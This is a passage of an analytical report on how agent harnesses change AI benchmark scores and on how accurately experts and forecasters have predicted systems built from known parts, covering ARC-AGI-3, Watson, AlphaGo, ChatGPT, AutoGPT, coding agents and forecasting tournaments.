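| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 52% | 60% | 54% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 11% | 17% | 11% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Average | 32% | 31% | 28% | 35% |

The harness averages differ by only 7 points, while the model averages range from 7% to 54%. Yet OpenHands gave Claude Opus 5 its best score and GPT-6 Astra its worst, and Pi did the reverse. Most of the harness effect depends on how well a particular model and harness fit together, so averaging over models hides it, while a study of one model in two harnesses can find a very large effect.

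How well a model fit a harness often depended on ordinary details such as time limits. Pi sets no time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes leaves the agent waiting until the task's deadline. This happened in 34 runs across two of the benchmarks. In one run, Kimi K3 started an image editor from the command line, left out the instruction that closes it, and received nothing more for the rest of the run. It made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but that harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout, and Kimi K3 found the cause and finished the task. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on more than half of its commands in Pi, which may be one reason it does well there. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept leaving a required part out of an editing command.

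Even a command timeout, which involves no new technique, can decide whether an agent succeeds. But the researchers ran each task only once per combination of model and harness, so small differences in the table mean little. Claude Opus 5 completed 36 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in Pi, a gap too big to be luck. Kimi K3's poor results in Pi are partly due to errors in the connection to the model's provider, which cut off its output in 25 of 62 runs. Those runs counted as failures.

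The large effects remain when runs are repeated. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran every task four times in four widely used harnesses. On 45 software repairs, the model MiniMax M3 averaged 63% in OpenCode and 31% in Codex's command-line harness. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts, it averaged 21% in OpenCode and 87% in Codex. On VitaBench, where agents handle customer services such as bookings, it scored between 45% and 51% in all four harnesses. Which of the two harnesses did better, and by how much, therefore depended on the kind of work.

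Studies disagree on whether weak models need a good harness more than strong ones do. Inkling's results on SWE-Bench Pro V2 fit the idea that they do, and Li and colleagues cite an earlier study, Harness-Bench, that found weaker models more sensitive to the harness. But in Li and colleagues' table, Claude Opus 5 varies by 27 points across harnesses and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest model, by 6, partly because a model that solves almost nothing can't score much lower. A harness can also lower a weak model's score. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), a model with 32 billion weights scored 66.6 at writing single functions with no harness, 39.6 in SWE-Agent with a limit of ten steps, and 63.5 with 75 steps. A smaller model with 7 billion weights improved from 5.9 without the harness to 24.5 in the ten-step version.

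If the harness does the difficult part of a task, differences between models can disappear. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark on collecting trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring was also faulty because it checked the form of the answer, not the records. When the researchers left those steps to the models and compared the records with the correct ones, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1. The researchers needed both changes to separate the models.

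A harness can also change how many tokens or how much money a task takes, with little change in how often the model succeeds. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, with nearly the same success rate. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, which also gave a lower score. A table of scores doesn't show these savings, but at a quarter of the price, a user with a fixed budget can afford four attempts instead of one, which helps a lot if the user can tell which attempt succeeded.

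### ARC-AGI-3 with and without a memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out what the controls do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions an AI system needs with the number that people needed. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, but only in a special setup. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quoted figures from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, showing that the model scored 70.3% in the standard setup.

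ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains what differs. In the Standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. For OpenAI's models, this means that the model's private reasoning stays available from one request to the next and that compaction summarises long histories. ARC Prize gives results for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at each setting for how much the model reasons:

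| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

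The adapter added 36 points at the highest reasoning setting and 80 at the low one. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score, perhaps because the model no longer had to work out the same rules again after forgetting them. The runs were also cheaper at every setting.

These scores separate the effect of the harness from the effect of switching from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Changing only the harness raises the best score from 62.7% to 99.9%, a gain of 37.2 points. Changing only the model raises it to 70.3%, a gain of 7.6 points. Changing both adds 37.3 points, less than the sum of the two gains, because the score can't go above 100%. The model matters more over a longer period. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, scored 55 points below GPT-6 Astra in the standard setup, at 7.8%.

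It is disputed whether the adapter gives the model something extra or the standard harness takes something away. OpenAI objected to the standard harness in July 2026, when it reported that retained reasoning and compaction had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI trains and deploys its models to keep their private reasoning as part of the conversation, but the official harness discarded that reasoning and cut off old history. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a fair comparison requires the same setup for everyone, without company-specific settings. It now reports both scores, one to compare models under equal conditions and the other to show how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

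Both sides have a point, but the adapted score is more relevant for judging what a system can do, because customers use GPT-6.2 Astra with its memory intact. Someone who had seen only the standard score would have underestimated the system by 30 points, even if they were right about how old its parts were.

Outside developers had found even larger effects with older models. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness that has the model write down each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the test's public games with Schema, against an official score of 13.3% at the time. Part of the gain came because the developers reran any game that scored below 80, using more reasoning, and kept the better result. Strands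 Agents, which makes another harness, reported 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, against an official 30.2%.

### Does training absorb what harnesses supply?

If developers train the next models to do what a harness makes current models do, a gain from the harness would be an early sign of what those next models can do without it. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) calls this internalisation and describes how developers now train planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into a model's weights. Step-by-step reasoning is the clearest case. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues counted it as a prompting technique with a gain of more than 9 on many tests, and companies have since trained models to reason this way without a special prompt.

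ARC-AGI-3 may be another case of absorption. Schema forced models to turn a game into explicit rules. A few months later, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra did something similar on its own, inventing a shorthand to record objects, rules and plans in its notes. With the provider's memory features, it did about as well on unpublished games as older models had with Schema on the public ones. This order of events fits absorption, but nobody has shown that OpenAI trained the model on such strategies, and a generally better model might have discovered them without such training.

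Polar, a training experiment that Li and colleagues cite, gives more direct evidence. Its developers trained the same model inside different harnesses. Training added 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the harness made for that model, and 22.6 points in Codex, apparently because the model had much more left to learn about the unfamiliar harness. Some gaps between harnesses therefore come from a lack of practice, which training can fix. Such gains are a poor guide to future abilities, because they only let the model do in one harness what it could already do in another.

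Zhang, Xu and colleagues doubt that better models will make harnesses matter less. They argue that recovery from errors depends on the information the harness returns, which a better model can't change, and note that Anthropic has redesigned Claude Code as its models improved instead of stripping it down. They also cite an automated search for better harnesses that raised the score of GPT-5.4, a strong model, from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.

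The hanging commands in Pi only partly support them. Kimi K3 could do nothing once its command had hung, but GPT-6 Astra often avoided the problem by setting a time limit in advance. Training can teach a model habits like setting time limits or running tests, but it can't give the model a computer to run the tests on or permission to read the user's files.

An improvement from a harness is therefore most likely to foreshadow an improvement in the models themselves when the harness supplies a way of working, such as planning, checking or keeping good notes. Even then, the next model may not catch up completely. On the hardest 51 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, where scores had more room to vary, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every harness, as we would expect if it had already learned what the harnesses provide. Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45, depending on the harness, and Inkling between 21 and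 32. GPT-6.2 Astra is much newer than the basic ideas behind these harnesses, but it still lost 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 when it had to rely on its own notes.

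## What did experts say about past systems built from known parts?

A large gain from combining known parts is evidence of how well experts judge such systems only if someone who knew the parts predicted what the whole would do before the outcome was clear. Experts made such predictions about five well-known systems: IBM's quiz program Watson, the Go program AlphaGo, ChatGPT, AutoGPT and the coding agents of late 2025. Some of their most quoted remarks are about how novel a system was rather than what it could do. When they did judge capability, they sometimes overestimated it and sometimes underestimated it.

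### IBM Watson (2011)

In January 2011, IBM's Watson beat two human champions at *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz with clues full of puns and allusions. Wrong answers cost money, so contestants have to judge how likely they are to be right before they buzz in. IBM's researchers estimated that a champion program would have to attempt about 70% of the clues, get more than 80% of those right, and spend no more than about three seconds on each.

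Existing programs fell far short of this, as Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) recount in *Building Watson*. PIQUANT, which four people at IBM had developed over six years, got 13% of clues right after four weeks of adaptation. OpenEphyra, an open-source program, stayed below 15%. The team then spent months adding algorithms from the research literature to the usual design, in which each question passes through a fixed series of stages. This made no significant difference, because techniques that had worked in one published system were hard to reproduce in another.

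Late in 2007, the team adopted a new design, DeepQA. For each clue, it produces several hundred candidate answers, and more than 50 scoring programs rate the better ones by different criteria. A statistical model, trained on old clues with known answers, sets the weight of each score and estimates how likely the final answer is to be right. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. A scorer that compares dates eliminated Thoreau, who lived in the 19th century.

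By the end of 2008, DeepQA got about 70% of its answers right when it attempted 70% of the clues, but it took two hours per clue. By 2010 it got about 85% right, and spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores had cut the time to between three and five seconds. Watson used more than 100 techniques, and most of its methods for analysing a question were already well understood. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues thought the way they combined the techniques mattered far more than any single one.

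One of their side experiments, on a separate question-answering test, supports this. PIQUANT and OpenEphyra each scored below 50%. When the team added parts of both to DeepQA and retrained its weights, DeepQA's score rose from about 35% to more than 60%, higher than either older system had scored on its own.

Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalled that executives had offered the challenge around IBM for several years and that only he was willing to take it on. "Most people didn't think it was possible," he wrote, and technical staff still had doubts after the executives approved it. These practitioners misjudged what was possible. But the doubters are anonymous, and the account comes from Ferrucci himself, who has some reason to make his success look unlikely.

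Ferrucci calls the doubts reasonable and attributes them to the difficulty of the problem, such as the irregular, playful language of the clues. The team's first attempt to combine published methods failed, which suggests that he was right. Nothing in his account suggests people dismissed the project because its methods were old. His own group knew the same methods and estimated in a feasibility study at the end of 2006 that success would take three to five years. It took about four.

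IBM then made the opposite mistake in medicine. After the quiz, Ferrucci described plans for a version that would rank possible diagnoses, show the evidence for each and ask doctors for missing facts. The MD Anderson Cancer Center spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it without using it to treat patients. In 2022, IBM sold much of its health-data business. One likely reason for these setbacks is that hospitals have few collections of cases with agreed answers comparable to the thousands of old *Jeopardy!* clues. The team had used those clues to set the system's weights and run more than 5,500 experiments in three years.

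### AlphaGo (2016)

AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui five games to nil in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. Its basic method, Monte Carlo tree search, was about ten years old. The program looks ahead through possible moves and evaluates a position with rollouts, which are fast simulated games from there to the end.

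DeepMind added two neural networks. The policy network learned to propose promising moves from games between strong human players. The value network estimates from the position alone who will win. It learned from more than 30 million positions, each from a different game that an improved version of the policy network played against itself.

Andrej Karpathy wrote in 2017 that AlphaGo consisted of "relatively standard techniques", but he added that the way DeepMind had combined them was not standard. DeepMind had measured how much the combination mattered by running a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with different parts, all on the same machine:

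| Parts in use | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Rollouts | 1457 |
| Policy network, without search | 1517 |
| Value network | 1655 |
| Rollouts and value network | 2077 |
| Policy and value networks | 2177 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2416 |
| All three | 2890 |

Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier Go programs, had an Elo rating of 1929. On its own, each of AlphaGo's parts was weaker than Crazy Stone, but every pair of parts was stronger. The full system was rated 474 points above the best pair. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated d points above an opponent should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games, so the full system should win about 94% of games against that pair.

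A gain of 400 rating points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so adding rating gains means multiplying odds. The policy network adds 959 points to rollouts alone and the value network adds 620. These gains sum to 1,579 points, but adding both networks together gained 1,433. Starting from the value network alone, the separate gains from the other two parts sum to 944 points, but adding both gained 1,235. Someone who had measured the pairs could therefore have predicted the full system's strength fairly well, though the estimate would have been too high if they started from rollouts and too low if they started from the value network.

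Hardware and the engineering to use it mattered as much as either network. With one search thread instead of 40, the full system was rated only 2203. Running the system across many machines, with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, raised its rating to 3140.

Most of the commonly quoted forecasts about Go were too pessimistic. David Levy, who had worked on game-playing programs for most of his life, admitted in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that he had been predicting a program would reach world-champion level around 2035. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, said in 2014 that it might take ten years, but added that he did not like making predictions. *Human vs Machine*, from CNRS News, published by France's national research agency, also reported that people generally expected it to take about another ten years.

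At a 2012 conference for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, a moderator asked an audience that included many Turing Award winners when computers would beat the best Go players. Some people raised their hands for 90 years and a fair number for ten, but only one person did for less than ten. He mentioned progress in analysing facial expressions, which has no bearing on Go. People also seem to have understood the question differently, so the vote is weak evidence of what they believed.

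Other experts came close to the actual date. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, predicted that a computer would beat the world champion at Go in about ten years, although he expected brute-force search to be the method that worked. Go programs had also been improving by roughly one amateur rank a year. At that rate, they would reach the world champion's level in about 2017 or 2024, depending on the estimate of the champion's lead.

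Coulom made his forecast before there was a strong neural network for predicting expert moves, one of AlphaGo's main components. DeepMind published one in December 2014, ten days after another team published a similar but weaker one. Irpan (2016), who had spent two semesters studying Monte Carlo tree search, defended Coulom on this ground the day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo. He found the result "very impressive, but not surprising". DeepMind's 2014 paper had ended with a first attempt to combine the network with search, and from then on the main obstacle seemed to be computing time.

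Irpan said this after the event, when it is easy to feel unsurprised. But Facebook's researchers were also working on Go and updated their paper the day before the announcement, which supports his view that the field was converging on a solution. In this case, knowing the parts helped people expect the jump.

Levy's mistake had a different cause. He reasoned that strong players cannot explain why a position is good, so programmers could not write that knowledge into a program. AlphaGo avoided the problem by learning from examples. Deep learning was already famous by 2015, so Levy underrated a known component. But he apparently did so because he was thinking of older ways of writing game programs, not because he was too familiar with deep learning.

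Irpan may have underrated the importance of combining the parts. He was most excited that the policy network, after training by self-play, won 85% of its games against the program Pachi without any search, compared with 11% for an earlier network. Connecting the network to a search seemed less important to him. But Pachi was rated 1,298 in DeepMind's tests, so an 85% win rate implies a rating of only about 1,600, while the full system reached 2,890. AlphaGo's search used the policy network trained on human games, not the one trained by self-play, so self-play helped the full system only through the value network. However, Irpan was judging what mattered for research, where a new way to learn can matter more than a stronger Go program.

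After AlphaGo's success, experts also disagreed about how far the approach would extend. According to a post in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, it was unclear whether the algorithm would work for board games in which Monte Carlo tree search is less effective. Karpathy stressed that Go is unusually convenient for a computer, with fixed rules, full information and perfect simulation. DeepMind (2017) reported that a successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. By 2018 a more general version had mastered chess and shogi, so the doubt about other board games did not last long. However, these successors no longer used rollouts, and the games still had the convenient features Karpathy listed.

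### ChatGPT (2022)

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"* lists the existing techniques it used. The transformer was five years old, companies had trained large language models with it for years, and OpenAI had already used human feedback to improve its models. The new part was a chat window that anyone could use.

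In January 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, told reporters and executives that ChatGPT was "not particularly innovative" and "nothing revolutionary", though it was "well put together". One of his reasons, quoted in Digital Journal, was that Yoshua Bengio had built the first neural language model about 20 years earlier. LeCun then posted that he was not criticising OpenAI's work but correcting a public and media perception that ChatGPT was a unique breakthrough. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative.’*, reports that AI researchers generally agreed with him.

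"Not particularly innovative" was a correct judgement about novelty, and "well put together" was praise for the integration. People often retell the remark as a famous failure to see what was coming, which is unfair.

LeCun did make capability judgements in the same weeks, with mixed results. According to NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*, he said OpenAI was not particularly advanced compared with other laboratories. He also expected competitors soon, and Google and Anthropic released rival chatbots within months. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its rivals took about a year to match it. The rivals may have had equivalent techniques in January 2023, but their lack of equivalent products suggests that turning those techniques into products was harder than LeCun implied.

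He also compared ChatGPT with Watson, which, in Carpenter's words, "never fulfilled the public's fantasy" of an all-knowing application. Nobody seems to have recorded him saying that ChatGPT would fade in the same way. If he meant that, he was wrong, since ChatGPT had about 800 million users by November 2025. His clearest forecast came in early February 2023, when he posted that large language models were an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI. He based this claim about the limits of a whole class of models on their weak grasp of the physical world and their inability to plan, not on the age of ChatGPT's parts. ChatGPT's popularity doesn't show whether he was right about those limits.

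LeCun also had a stake in the matter. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released Galactica, a language model for science that he supported, then withdrew it after three days of complaints about false information. He maintained that Galactica produced fewer falsehoods than ChatGPT, and said large companies had held such products back because they had more to lose than start-ups.

OpenAI's own staff also failed to foresee ChatGPT's success. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In autumn 2022 the company had shelved the chatbot to work on tools for particular fields, and it returned to the idea only when those tools failed to catch on internally. Employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000 (report quoted in Willison, 2023), but a million people signed up within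 five days.

Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, gave an explanation that closely fits the familiarity hypothesis: "We work on these models so much, we forget how surprising they can be". Her colleague John Schulman had expected ChatGPT to gain a following, but not mainstream popularity. But both were talking about how the public would react. They had used ChatGPT for months and knew what it could do, and OpenAI had offered developers models trained in a similar way since January 2022. Like OpenClaw, ChatGPT made an existing ability much easier to use, and its builders underestimated how many people would want that.

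### AutoGPT (2023)

AutoGPT, released at the end of March 2023, had GPT-4 set itself subtasks, search the web, save notes to files and decide what to do next. All of these parts already existed. Programmers were enthusiastic, and the project gathered more than 100,000 GitHub stars within weeks. Karpathy called such programs the next frontier of prompt engineering. He compared a call to GPT to a single computer instruction, since people could string many calls together into a program.

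Han Xiao, who ran the software company Jina AI, soon objected that AutoGPT was too expensive for real work and got stuck too easily. He calculated that a task of 50 steps could cost $14.40. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens at the time, so a step with 6,400 input tokens and 1,600 output tokens cost about $0.29. The user paid this for every step, including those where the program was stuck in a loop.

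Xiao's judgement of what a system of known parts could do was right, as most users soon found. A sceptic who concluded that such loops would never be much use would have been wrong within three years. Karpathy was right about the direction, but anyone who took his remark as a description of what AutoGPT could do in April 2023 expected too much. Whether an expert was right in this case depends on whether the claim was about the program or the design, and on how many years one allows.

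### Coding agents (2025 to 2026)

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy said that agents did not yet work and that fixing their problems would take about a decade. He said they were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer well and did not remember what they had learned. He had just written a small language-model project largely by hand because agents kept misunderstanding his unusual code. He based his opinion on using the tools himself and did not cite the age of their parts.

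By late January 2026 he had changed his mind about coding. He reported that in November he had written about 80% of his code himself, with some autocomplete, and that in December agents wrote about 80% of it. His October forecast concerned agents that could do an employee's work, a higher standard, so this change did not refute all of it. But he had been far too pessimistic about programming, the work he knows best.

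Willison has collected posts on his website by others who described the same change, including Max Woolf, a programmer who had been sceptical of coding agents. Woolf started with simple programs that collected details of YouTube videos and eventually tried to port scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library. Programmers who tried the new agents and remained unimpressed are likely to be missing from the collection, because they had little reason to write a post and their posts would not have fitted the theme.

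Experts disagree on whether the model or the harness had changed. Willison (2026) credited the models, which he said had improved incrementally until they crossed an "invisible capability line". *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) emphasised the combination of a new model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with the Claude Code harness. Random Chaos' *Six months of LLM progress*, a summary of a talk by Willison, mentions a year of training models by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, as well as the Codex and Claude Code harnesses. Karpathy said in January that the models had crossed a threshold of coherence, but a month earlier he had written that he could be ten times as productive if he properly combined the tools that had appeared over the past year.

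The timing suggests that the improvement came more from the models than from the harnesses. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, nine months before the change, while Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 both came out in November. An old harness can't by itself explain a sudden improvement, although both companies kept revising theirs. Small gains per step compound over a long task, so an incremental gain in the model can explain it.

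This makes the case ambiguous evidence for the hypothesis. Karpathy misjudged how soon a working combination would arrive, but what was missing seems to have been further training of the model. He had correctly named the models' lack of intelligence as a main obstacle, and his mistake was about how soon they would improve.

### How the famous cases mislead

All five systems are famous, and four of them had at least one spectacular success. A sample like that exaggerates how often experts are wrong when they dismiss a new system. Suppose experts dismiss 100 new systems and ten of them succeed. The experts are wrong 10% of the time. But if people remember all ten successes and only two of the 90 failures, the experts appear to have been wrong in ten of 12 cases, or 83% of the time.

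Two of the less memorable cases are Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 and its science model Galactica, both released within months of ChatGPT. Like ChatGPT, they were large language models built with known methods, and Carpenter describes the bad press each received. The scientists who complained about Galactica's false information were right, but nobody cites them as examples of good judgement.

Large errors in either direction make better stories than accurate forecasts, so famous examples can also overrepresent predictions that were too optimistic. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (Open Philanthropy, 2016). It took about 40 years. Someone who collected only stories like Simon's would conclude that AI experts expect progress too soon.

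Levy's date of 2035 for Go was a large error, and someone who knew only that forecast would think him a poor judge, but the other four forecasts he recounts were correct. In 1968 he bet £500 that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and he won. He then won another bet for a further five years. He also correctly predicted that a program would first beat the reigning world chess champion in 1997, and that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. He chose which forecasts to recount, so his full record may be worse.

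A fair sample would start from a list of systems chosen without regard to their success. It could include every system that certain laboratories announced between 2015 and 2025 and built mainly from published parts, including forgotten ones that they withdrew. A second list, for comparison, would contain advances that depended on a new method or a much larger training run.

The researchers would then need dated statements from a fixed group of practitioners, preferably everyone in the group, because people who speak to reporters tend to have strong views. Readers who did not know how each system turned out would sort the statements into novelty judgements and capability judgements. Each capability judgement would also need a measure of success and a deadline, as Levy's forecasts had, because words like "impressive" and "overhyped" can't be scored.

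If experts underrated 30% of integrations and 15% of other advances, such a study would need about 120 independent judgements of integrations and 120 of other advances to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Ten experts who comment on the same system in the same week may have read the same articles, so their comments count as fewer than ten independent judgements.

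The five cases still help show why experts went wrong. The capability judgements in the table that were too low were based on the difficulty of the task, a missing component or poor results with the tools of the day. No one who made them is on record arguing that the system would achieve little because its parts were old. The guess by OpenAI's staff comes closest to showing an effect of familiarity, but it was about popularity rather than capability.

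| System | Who judged, and when | Judgement | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | Ferrucci's group, 2006 | Quiz champion in three to five years | Capability | Right |
| Watson | IBM technical staff, about 2007 | Probably not feasible | Capability | Too low |
| Watson | IBM, after 2011 | Will help doctors diagnose and treat patients | Capability | Too high |
| AlphaGo | Coulom, 2014 | Perhaps ten more years | Capability | Too low, but made before strong policy networks |
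| AlphaGo | Levy, until 2016 | World-champion level around 2035 | Capability | Too low |
| AlphaGo | Irpan, 2016 | Impressive but not surprising | Capability | No score, made after the result |
| AlphaGo | Karpathy, 2017 | Standard techniques, unusual combination | Novelty | Right |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI staff, 2022 | At most 100,000 users in the first week | Popularity | Too low |
| ChatGPT | LeCun, January 2023 | Not particularly innovative | Novelty | Right |
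| ChatGPT | LeCun, January 2023 | Rivals are level and will soon compete | Capability | Partly right |
| AutoGPT | Karpathy, April 2023 | The next frontier | Capability | Right about the design, too early for the program |
| AutoGPT | Xiao, April 2023 | Too costly and unreliable for real work | Capability | Right |
| Coding agents | Karpathy, October 2025 | Working agents about a decade away | Capability | Too low for programming |

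## Do forecasting records show that experts underrate these jumps?

Forecasting tournaments and surveys avoid the main weakness of famous anecdotes, because their organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers and report the surprising results along with the unsurprising ones. Participants also have to give numbers and dates. In these records, AI experts have often expected too little progress on AI benchmarks, but generalist forecasters have mostly done no better, and in the earliest record they did much worse. It is harder to tell whether integration contributed to the errors, because participants predict how high a score will go, not how a system will reach it.

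### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a track record of accurate forecasts) took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The experts came from all these fields, so only some of them worked on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have known answers. For four AI outcomes, the institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

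| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One unlikely outcome wouldn't show that the forecasts were too low, but all four happened. If they were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a 0.2% chance of that, and the superforecasters' about 0.003%. They were not independent, because faster progress in language models makes all four more likely. If the least likely outcome guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would be 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. Both groups therefore probably underestimated AI progress, but four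 linked outcomes are much weaker evidence of this than four independent ones.

The experts gave the actual outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the generalists did, which counts against the familiarity hypothesis. Their advantage did not extend to other subjects, and across all the resolved questions, experts answering in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters.

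Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts also expected more change in AI than the superforecasters did, but there their forecasts were more accurate.

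The four AI outcomes also have little to do with integration. A model can answer the questions in MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in a single reply, without a harness. The Olympiad systems from OpenAI and Google wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof-checking program. Google's system explored several solutions in parallel, an old technique, but most of the progress came from larger models and better training. So the tournament mainly shows people underrating advances in the models themselves, which the hypothesis contrasts with integration.

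Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods: predicting no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Still, a forecast can be too low simply because the forecaster ignored a trend, so a low forecast doesn't always need a special explanation.

### A survey of benchmark scores in 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI analysed answers from 421 forecasters, most of whom had found the survey through social media or AI Digest's newsletter. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 60 people reported more than five years of it. Half of the participants expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The participants were therefore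 mostly junior practitioners, and more inclined than most people to expect rapid progress.

The survey covered five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Actual score | Actual odds ÷ forecast odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 2.8 |
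| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

The last column compares the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, because a percentage point is worth more near the top of a scale. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was only 7 points too high, but raising 81% to 88% would mean eliminating more than a third of the remaining failures. Measured in odds, this overestimate was about as large as the 13-point underestimate on OSWorld. Cybench was the biggest miss. (RE-Bench has no odds because its scores aren't percentages. On that scale, 1 is the level that human experts set.)

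A few dozen participants explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the error. Some people reasoned from the benchmark's difficulty instead of extending the trend in its scores. Others expected AI companies not to publicize high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, participants argued that the new reasoning models were well suited to coding, that companies were working hard to raise this score, and that benchmark scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they start climbing. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and is slightly puzzled that the score did not go higher. None of its explanations involves the age of a system's parts or the value of combining them.

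The errors don't suggest that forecasters underrate integration either. Four of the five benchmarks require an agent that runs code, attacks a program or operates a desktop, so a better harness could have raised all four scores. The median forecast was about right for one of them, too high for one and too low for two. If practitioners regularly underrated what a harness adds, they would probably have underestimated the SWE-bench Verified score as well. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher but no more accurate forecasts than the rest.

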